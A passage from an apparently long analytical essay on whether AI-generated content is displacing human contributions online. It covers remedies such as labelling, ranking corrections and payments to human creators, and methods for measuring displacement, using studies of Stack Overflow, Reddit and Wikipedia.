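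A participant in the *Also very rough response* thread offers a more hopeful argument based on Voltaire. The court of Louis XVI read his work despite his hostile opinions because few writers were as witty. If AI makes wit abundant, a small amount of content that favours human interests could be about as engaging as everything else put together, and people might prefer it. On this view, even 1% of the pool could be enough, but that content would still have to reach people, which depends on the recommender.

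Competition between AI systems doesn't correct a bias they all share. In the experiments on AI–AI bias, five models all preferred product descriptions that GPT-4 had written, without any agreement among them. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), expects many competing AI systems to check one another because they have no reason to collude against humanity, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require collusion. Cowen also asks when people were ever in control of society, which is a useful reminder not to compare AI with an imaginary past.

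Another reason for optimism is that agents follow instructions, which can carry human wishes into a loop even if nobody reads the output. Moltbook's agents, for example, slowed down when the site changed its files. Smith's bots also followed instructions, but those expressed only his wish for royalties. Instructions can also leave things out, which is how one person in Anthropic's trial market ended up with two identical snowboards.

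Tests against the world can keep a loop accurate without human input. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) mentions move 37, a highly unconventional move by the Go program AlphaGo in its match against Lee Sedol. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a program can play very differently from humans and still be right about the game. Proof checkers and software tests do the same for mathematics and code, but no such rule can establish whether a museum is open or a song is worth hearing.

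*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for giving too little detail about the social processes they rely on. The seven cases supply some of it. The argument about culture fits AI search best, because machines choose among sources that the reader never sees, and music worst, because listeners hear the product and can refuse it. How well it fits seems to depend less on who makes the work than on whether people can see what they are missing.

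Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond once people understand it better. Kolt and colleagues warn that intervention may no longer work by the time the evidence is clear, as when a government closes its borders after a disease has spread. Among the cases, Deezer began labelling AI music within months of starting to detect it, while Smith's bots ran for years after the first warnings.

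### What each remedy changes

Provenance labels show where material came from. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form, with four extra months for systems already on the market. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them, but private individuals acting in a personal capacity are exempt.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested how Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube label AI-generated material. They uploaded output from ten popular AI tools, all of it carrying standard marks, and the platforms labelled 61%. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts on sensitive subjects that experts identified as deepfakes. Those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

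The platforms also commonly removed the marks from uploaded files. This matters for closed loops because a crawler that later collects those files for training can no longer read their origin.

Labels have mixed effects on people. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews experiments in which labels made misleading posts less believable, but labels that only marked a post as AI-made hardly changed people's intention to engage with it. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies in which engagement did fall. Recommenders learn from engagement, so a label that doesn't change what people watch can't offset a recommender's bias toward AI-made videos.

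Labels on AI-generated pictures can also mislead. In one experiment that *Unspectacular Feed* reviews, labels made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI ones.

Changes to ranking affect which texts machines select. Huang and colleagues tested two fixes. Correcting the numerical representations cut the average bias by 33% to 90%, depending on the retriever, and needs only one small calculation per passage and no retraining. Choosing different training examples cut the average bias by about three quarters but made the search results less relevant. Xion and Nejdl found that training on one collection of human-written text produced a clear shift towards human writing.

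None of this would have helped much in Yu and colleagues' experiment when BM25 did the ranking, because the digests ranked higher because of their content. A ranker would have to count independent sources instead of pages. In the museum example, a ranker could ignore the old digests if it had a record that they came from earlier versions of the two human pages. Yu and colleagues suggest recording each page's sources before adding it to the search index, but haven't tested this.

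Druck and Smith found that answers in their simulations collapsed less often when the search program supplied smaller excerpts, perhaps because no single excerpt then contained a complete answer. They also note that diversifying search results helps only if varied, relevant pages exist.

Requiring proof that an account is human would shrink the machine audience, but none of the seven cases includes a measurement of its effect on a loop. The requirement might have made Smith's fraud smaller without ending it. He estimated that each bot account would earn about $95 a month, so he could have paid people $20 a month to lend their identities and still made a profit. But finding thousands of willing people would have been slower and harder to keep secret.

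If the service had paid each subscriber's fee only to the musicians that subscriber played, it would have removed the profit without having to recognise the bots. This would also have redistributed money among honest musicians.

Paying for human work adds human input instead of removing machine output. In the earlier publishing example, a licence fee of $60 per article would let the publisher break even. Sahoo proposes requiring AI companies in creative fields to share licensing revenue with human creators, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation. There is no evidence yet that either proposal works. Both would also need a way to tell who did the work, since a writer could take the money and have a chatbot write the article.

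Limits on output counter the ease of producing it, and Moltbook's cap on new agents had one of the clearest measured effects of any remedy. Some sites go further. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the programmers' forum Stack Overflow forbids posting any AI-generated content. However, limits don't bring in anything new from people.

Faster correction requires people with the power to intervene. For a single purchase, an agent can ask its owner before paying. For culture as a whole, Sahoo proposes citizens' assemblies whose decisions would bind regulators. Each field would have an assembly every 18 months. Because that is slow compared with AI development, Sahoo also wants new kinds of cultural AI to need permission before release. This would catch some problems early but also delay harmless products.

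Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government that protects people from machine-made culture also gains power over what they read and believe. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit argues that people who expect another institution to fix the problem forget that AI is making that institution less dependent on people too.

Kulveit and colleagues regard most limits on AI as stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a rule grows with the value that the rule sacrifices. This is a reason to expect search companies to adopt Huang and colleagues' correction, which sacrifices little, sooner than the training method that makes search results worse.

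## How to measure whether human content is being displaced

Testing whether any of these remedies works would require measuring four things about an online environment: what people and machines produce, what search engines and feeds show, what people use, and whether the environment responds when people change. The fourth is needed to detect decoupling, because the first three can show only displacement.

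### Shares and absolute output

Most estimates of production give a share, such as the quarter of web pages that contain AI text. If people produce H items in a year and machines produce M, the human share is H/(H + M). It falls whenever machine output grows faster than human output, even if nobody writes less. To measure displacement, one needs H itself and an estimate of H₀, the number of items people would have produced without the machines:

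displacement = (H₀ − H)/H₀.

In an invented example, people post 80,000 recipes on a cooking site in 2022 and machines post 20,000. In 2026 people post 100,000 and machines post 150,000. The human share has fallen from 80% to 40%, although people are posting 25% more recipes. Whether machines have displaced any human recipes depends on H₀, the number people would have posted without machines, which nobody can observe. One way to estimate H₀ is to assume that human recipes would have grown at the same rate as posts on a site with few machine posts, perhaps a forum where people show photographs of their own knitting.

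| Growth of the comparison site | Recipes expected from people | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88,000 | −14% |
| 25% | 100,000 | 0% |
| 50% | 120,000 | 17% |

In the top row, people posted more than expected, perhaps because chatbots helped them write. In the bottom row, machines have displaced a sixth of human output, although people are posting more recipes than before.

Long before ChatGPT, a program called Lsjbot, built by the linguist Sverker Johansson, was writing Wikipedia articles in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that the Cebuano edition grew from 1.2 million articles in 2015 to 6.1 million in 2025. It is now the second largest edition, though it has few active users. English Wikipedia grew from 4.6 to 6.9 million articles over the same decade, and the Cebuano articles seem unlikely to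 have discouraged anyone from writing English ones.

*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) studied Korean Wikipedia after an AI tool called WikiVault was introduced. It estimates that after four weeks, existing articles were 2.6 times as long and had about twice as many views, though the uncertainty interval for views runs from 6% more to nearly four times as many. The rate of new articles unique to Korean Wikipedia stayed about the same. The tool seems to have added text without displacing local subjects, at least over those four weeks.

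Production counts need dated items, reliable labels for who wrote them, and several years of data from before machine-written content appeared. They can mislead even when the labels are right, because a review by someone who ate at a restaurant counts the same as a person's summary of ten other reviews. If such summaries replaced diners' reviews one for one, the count of human-written items would stay the same.

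### Questions on Stack Overflow

The steepest measured fall in human contributions is on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports a 99.3% fall from the peak of 207,204 questions in March 2014. The figures come from the site's public database, which omits deleted questions. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably a little steeper.

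The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow began falling years before ChatGPT. People asked 2.18 million questions in 2016 and 1.34 million in 2022, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates a faster decline to June 2020. The table extends two of the earlier trends to give rough estimates of what would have happened without ChatGPT.

| Year | Questions asked | If the 2016–22 trend had continued | If the 2020–22 trend had continued |
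|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,000 | – | – |
| 2023 | 789,000 | 1,231,000 | 1,134,000 |
| 2024 | 399,000 | 1,134,000 | 962,000 |
| 2025 | 109,000 | 1,045,000 | 817,000 |

Even the steeper trend predicts seven and a half times as many questions in 2025 as people asked. The earlier decline therefore explains only part of the fall, but AI doesn't necessarily explain the rest. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg points to a moderators' strike in 2023 and later changes to the site's policy on AI content. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, got no response or were voted down without explanation. That finding is hard to reconcile with PPC Land's view that the question count is an unusually clean measure of programmers choosing a chatbot over a forum. The decline may also have reinforced itself, since people have less reason to ask questions where few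 remain to answer them.

*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) compared activity before and after ChatGPT's release and found 22% fewer answers afterward. It had no comparison group, so it can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the decline that had already begun.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, used a better design called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a group exposed to something with the change in a similar but less exposed group over the same period. Their comparison sites were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese equivalent, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and two mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT then answered badly. They also allowed each site its own linear trend, so a steady earlier decline wouldn't count as an effect of ChatGPT.

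By this measure, ChatGPT reduced posts on Stack Overflow by an average of 16%, and by about 25% at the end of April 2023. The estimate for questions alone was 12%, with weaker statistical support. The design can't rule out causes specific to Stack Overflow, and events in Russia or China could have changed posting on the comparison sites.

The average votes per post on Stack Overflow didn't change after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that ChatGPT replaced good posts as well as poor ones. But *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites later research that found the remaining questions were harder and longer. If so, a count of questions overstates how much the site has lost.

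Some of the missing human input has moved to conversations with chatbots. Programmers now describe their problems to chatbots and tell them when a solution fails. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that only the chatbot's owner can learn from those conversations. Public human writing could therefore shrink while the human input available to a large AI company grows.

### Reddit and the choice of comparison

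Reddit hasn't had a comparable fall. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tracked 26 communities where people ask for facts or procedures, such as legal advice and technical support, and used 90 hobby communities, on subjects like knitting and houseplants, as a comparison group. It compared the six months after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier to cancel out seasonal habits.

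Posts in the informational communities rose 5.1% relative to those in the hobby communities (95% interval −3.4% to +14%). This interval excludes the 8.3% fall that an earlier study reported for Reddit advice communities.

Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis at 66 pretend launch dates before ChatGPT's release, when ChatGPT could not have caused any effect. In six communities for idle curiosity, including one where people ask for simple explanations, posts fell by 18.3% after the real launch, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance. But posts also fell by about 18% on average after the pretend launches. Someone who looked only at the real date would have blamed ChatGPT for a decline that was at least five years old.

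They suggest that this kind of drift could explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies. They also write that none of those studies used a less exposed comparison group over the same months, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did, using other websites.

A stable count could still conceal displacement if machines had written some of the posts. Suppose the true count fell by 3.4%, the worst case in the interval. For human posts to have fallen by 8.3%, the extra machine-written share m would have to satisfy

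0.966 × (1 − m) = 0.917, which gives m = 5.1%.

Ibrahim and Zaki ran a detector on 274,411 posts. Machine writing had risen by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the informational communities than in the hobby ones, below the 5.1 points needed. The true difference could still exceed 5.1, since the upper limits reach 6.5 points if the machine posts resemble those of a recent model. The evidence on replies is even weaker, because neither of the two detectors could reliably recognise replies from DeepSeek-V3 or GLM-5.2. The study found no extra machine-written replies, but the detectors may have missed them.

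The main comparison also ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots. In 2024–25, posts to the informational communities, relative to the hobby ones, were 24% higher than in 2021–22. This rise makes a large hidden fall less likely, but it is weak evidence about ChatGPT's effect because by then Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and was showing AI Overviews, its AI-written answers.

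### What search engines and feeds show

The exposure share weights each item by v, the number of times people see it:

exposure share = sum of v over machine-made items ÷ sum of v over all items.

Here too one needs an absolute count, because a feed can show people more machine-made posts without showing them fewer human-made ones.

Platforms have the logs for this calculation. Outsiders can ask volunteers to record what appears on their screens, but volunteers may use the platform differently from other people. Both methods can overstate attention, because an autoplaying video counts as shown even if the viewer looks away.

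Diversity measures describe how varied the displayed material is. The simplest counts distinct sources, but one site may supply nearly everything. A better version is the effective number of sources,

N = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …),

where each p is one source's share of the citations. With five sites cited equally often, N is 5. If one site gets 60% of the citations and the other four get 10% each, N is 1/0.40, or 2.5.

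Even this measure counts ten sites that copied one press release as ten sources. The share of machine-written pages is no substitute for it. Yu and colleagues write that source diversity collapsed in their search experiment, but they measured the share of machine-written pages. One machine-written digest can draw on several human authors, so diversity might have fallen by less than that share suggests.

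Similarity between answers is another common measure. A researcher asks the same question n times, gives each pair of answers a similarity score, and averages the scores over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. High similarity may only mean that the question has one correct answer. Low similarity isn't reassuring by itself either, because a program that invented a different closing day for the museum every time would score very well on variety even though its answers were unrelated to the museum's actual schedule.

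### What people use: visits to Wikipedia

Use includes visits, reading time, purchases and contributions. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles and to the same articles in German. Google began showing AI Overviews by default in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany until 2025. In difference-in-differences, the estimated effect on visits is

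effect = (after ÷ before, exposed group) ÷ (after ÷ before, comparison group) − 1.

Average monthly search visits per article fell from 4,222 to 3,559 in English (a ratio of 0.843) and from 624 to 557 in German (0.892). The effect on English articles relative to German ones is therefore 0.843/0.892 − 1, or about −5.5%. The same calculation with French articles gives −4.8%. A simple before-and-after comparison for English alone gives −16%, about three times as large.

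Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia loses about 100 million visits a month to AI answers in search results. Only about 40% of its traffic comes from the United States, and many searches there showed no AI answer, so the effect on searches that did was probably larger. In a randomised experiment that PPC Land describes, AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8% when they appeared.

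Seasonal differences could bias the Wikipedia estimate. It compares December to April with May to December, and lookups may fall by different amounts in summer among English and German readers. Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that mismatched months would have biased one of their comparisons by about 4%, nearly as much as the effect on Wikipedia. Google also disputes the measure of search visits, as Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*.

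AI answers can also send people to human writing. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study in which Google's AI Overviews raised the number of comments in Reddit communities by 12%, with no detectable change in the number of posts. The overviews often cite Reddit, which may bring in readers who join the discussion.

Human visits are difficult to count. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, attributes 35% of its page views to bots. In May 2025 it noticed a surge of traffic from Brazil that turned out to come from bots built to look human. According to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*, human visits had seemed to be holding up until Wikimedia improved its bot detection, which revealed a fall of about 8% from the year before.

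People who stop visiting Wikipedia may still use what its editors wrote, because AI answers may contain it. But they read it without seeing the "edit" button or the appeal for donations, and the editors never learn that anyone read their work. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes Wikimedia's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors.

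### Have Wikipedia's editors left?

So far there is little evidence that ChatGPT has reduced editing on Wikipedia. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) examined twelve language editions and found hints that page views grew less where ChatGPT was available, but no sign of an effect on edits or the number of editors.

That result could hide an effect on the articles ChatGPT replaces most easily, because it averages them with others. Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, therefore had GPT-3.5 write its own versions of 2,206 popular, recently created articles, then compared the articles that closely matched its versions with those that didn't. In an article's first six months, close matches lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the others. They also lost about seven edits a month, but chance could explain that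 difference.

Most of this gap opened because views of the poorly matched articles rose, while views of the closely matched articles hardly changed. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the poorly matched group probably includes more articles about later news. A few big news stories could widen the gap even if no reader switched to ChatGPT.

Longer trends are also ambiguous. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, reports that new registrations across Wikimedia's projects fell by 36% between 2016 and 2025 while edits rose by 37%. Henner concludes that fewer editors are working harder, but he bases this on all edits divided by new accounts, a ratio that could double without any change in the number of active editors. Edit counts also need careful filtering because approved bots make nearly 40% of Wikipedia's edits, according to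 Seets and colleagues.

Henner doubts that AI is the main cause of the falling readership, and blames a generation that scrolls through short fragments instead of searching for articles. *Wikipedia at 25*, a personal essay written with an AI's help, offers little direct evidence for that explanation. But registrations began to decline well before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole cause. A loss of readers may take several years to affect editors, so it's worth continuing to measure.

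### Testing whether an environment responds to people

The following tests of responsiveness are proposals. Each starts with a change on the human side and checks whether the machine-made side follows.

**Correction time.** Researchers could list several hundred minor facts that will change on a known date, such as opening hours and bus routes, and match each with a similar fact that will stay the same. They would ask several AI assistants about all of them every day and record how long it takes until half the answers about the changed facts are correct. The unchanged facts would show how often the assistants make mistakes about such facts even when nothing has changed.

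This could even give a rough estimate of g, the share of human input in the illustrative model. In that model, the fraction of a change that still hasn't come through after n rounds is (1 − g)ⁿ. If half remains after n rounds, then

g = 1 − 0.5^(1/n).

A delay of seven rounds, for example, would imply that g is about 9%. But nobody knows how many days a round takes on the web, and the length surely varies by subject.

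Fast corrections could also be misleading. An assistant might give the right hours because it read the museum's own website, while a hundred other pages still list the old ones, so researchers should check those pages too. In the test described earlier, AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week, but replacing an old answer that many pages repeat will probably take longer.

**Response to ratings.** A platform could ask verified people to rate a thousand items, then give its recommender the ratings for a random half and withhold the rest. If disliked items get less exposure when the recommender has their ratings than when it doesn't, human judgment affects the ranking. Repeating the test with ratings from bots would show whether the recommender responds differently to human and bot ratings. The raters would need to resemble the platform's users, or the test would measure the influence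 of an unusual group.

For each claim in an AI answer, a researcher could count the **steps to a first-hand source** by following the citations back to someone who saw, measured or decided the thing in question. The important results are the typical number of steps and the share of chains that never reach such a person. In the museum example, the tourist's answer relies on a travel page that cites nobody, so its chain has no first-hand source.

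Tracing a claim back to a first-hand source takes patience but needs no access to a platform. It can mislead when a writer visited a museum but didn't mention it, or when a company is the first-hand source for flattering claims about its own product. A long chain of pages isn't necessarily bad either, since news of a museum's changed closing day can pass through five pages intact if each one is updated.

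### Readings for and against decoupling

Much of this research concerns Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and Reddit because their activity is unusually easy for outsiders to study. These sites may not be representative of those that keep their records private. Even Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, who had visit counts for every article, couldn't see which Google searches had displayed an AI answer.

No finite test can prove that an environment will never respond, but a year without a response would be strong evidence of decoupling in practice, especially if a similar environment responded within days. The table's readings on production, exposure and diversity are weak evidence by themselves, because an environment that still follows people closely could produce any of them.

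| Indicator | Would count for decoupling | Would count against it | Data that usually only platforms hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human output | First-hand reports fall far below a comparison group | First-hand reports keep pace with the comparison group | Deleted posts, account histories |
| Exposure | New human-made work almost never reaches anyone | People regularly see new human-made work | Complete records of what each user saw |
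| Diversity | Answers stay alike after the facts diverge | Answers vary when the facts do | Pages that a search retrieved but didn't cite |
| Use | Material keeps its place after people stop using it | Material loses its place when people leave | Bot-filtered visits, reading time, repeat purchases |
| Correction time | Answers stay wrong a year after the source changes | Answers change, even if slowly | When the search index last copied each page |
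| Response to ratings | Rankings ignore verified people's ratings | Rankings follow those ratings | Ratings, ranking scores, the ability to run the test |
| Steps to a first-hand source | Most chains never reach one, and answers ignore changes there | Most chains reach one, and answers follow it | Sources behind answers that cite nothing |
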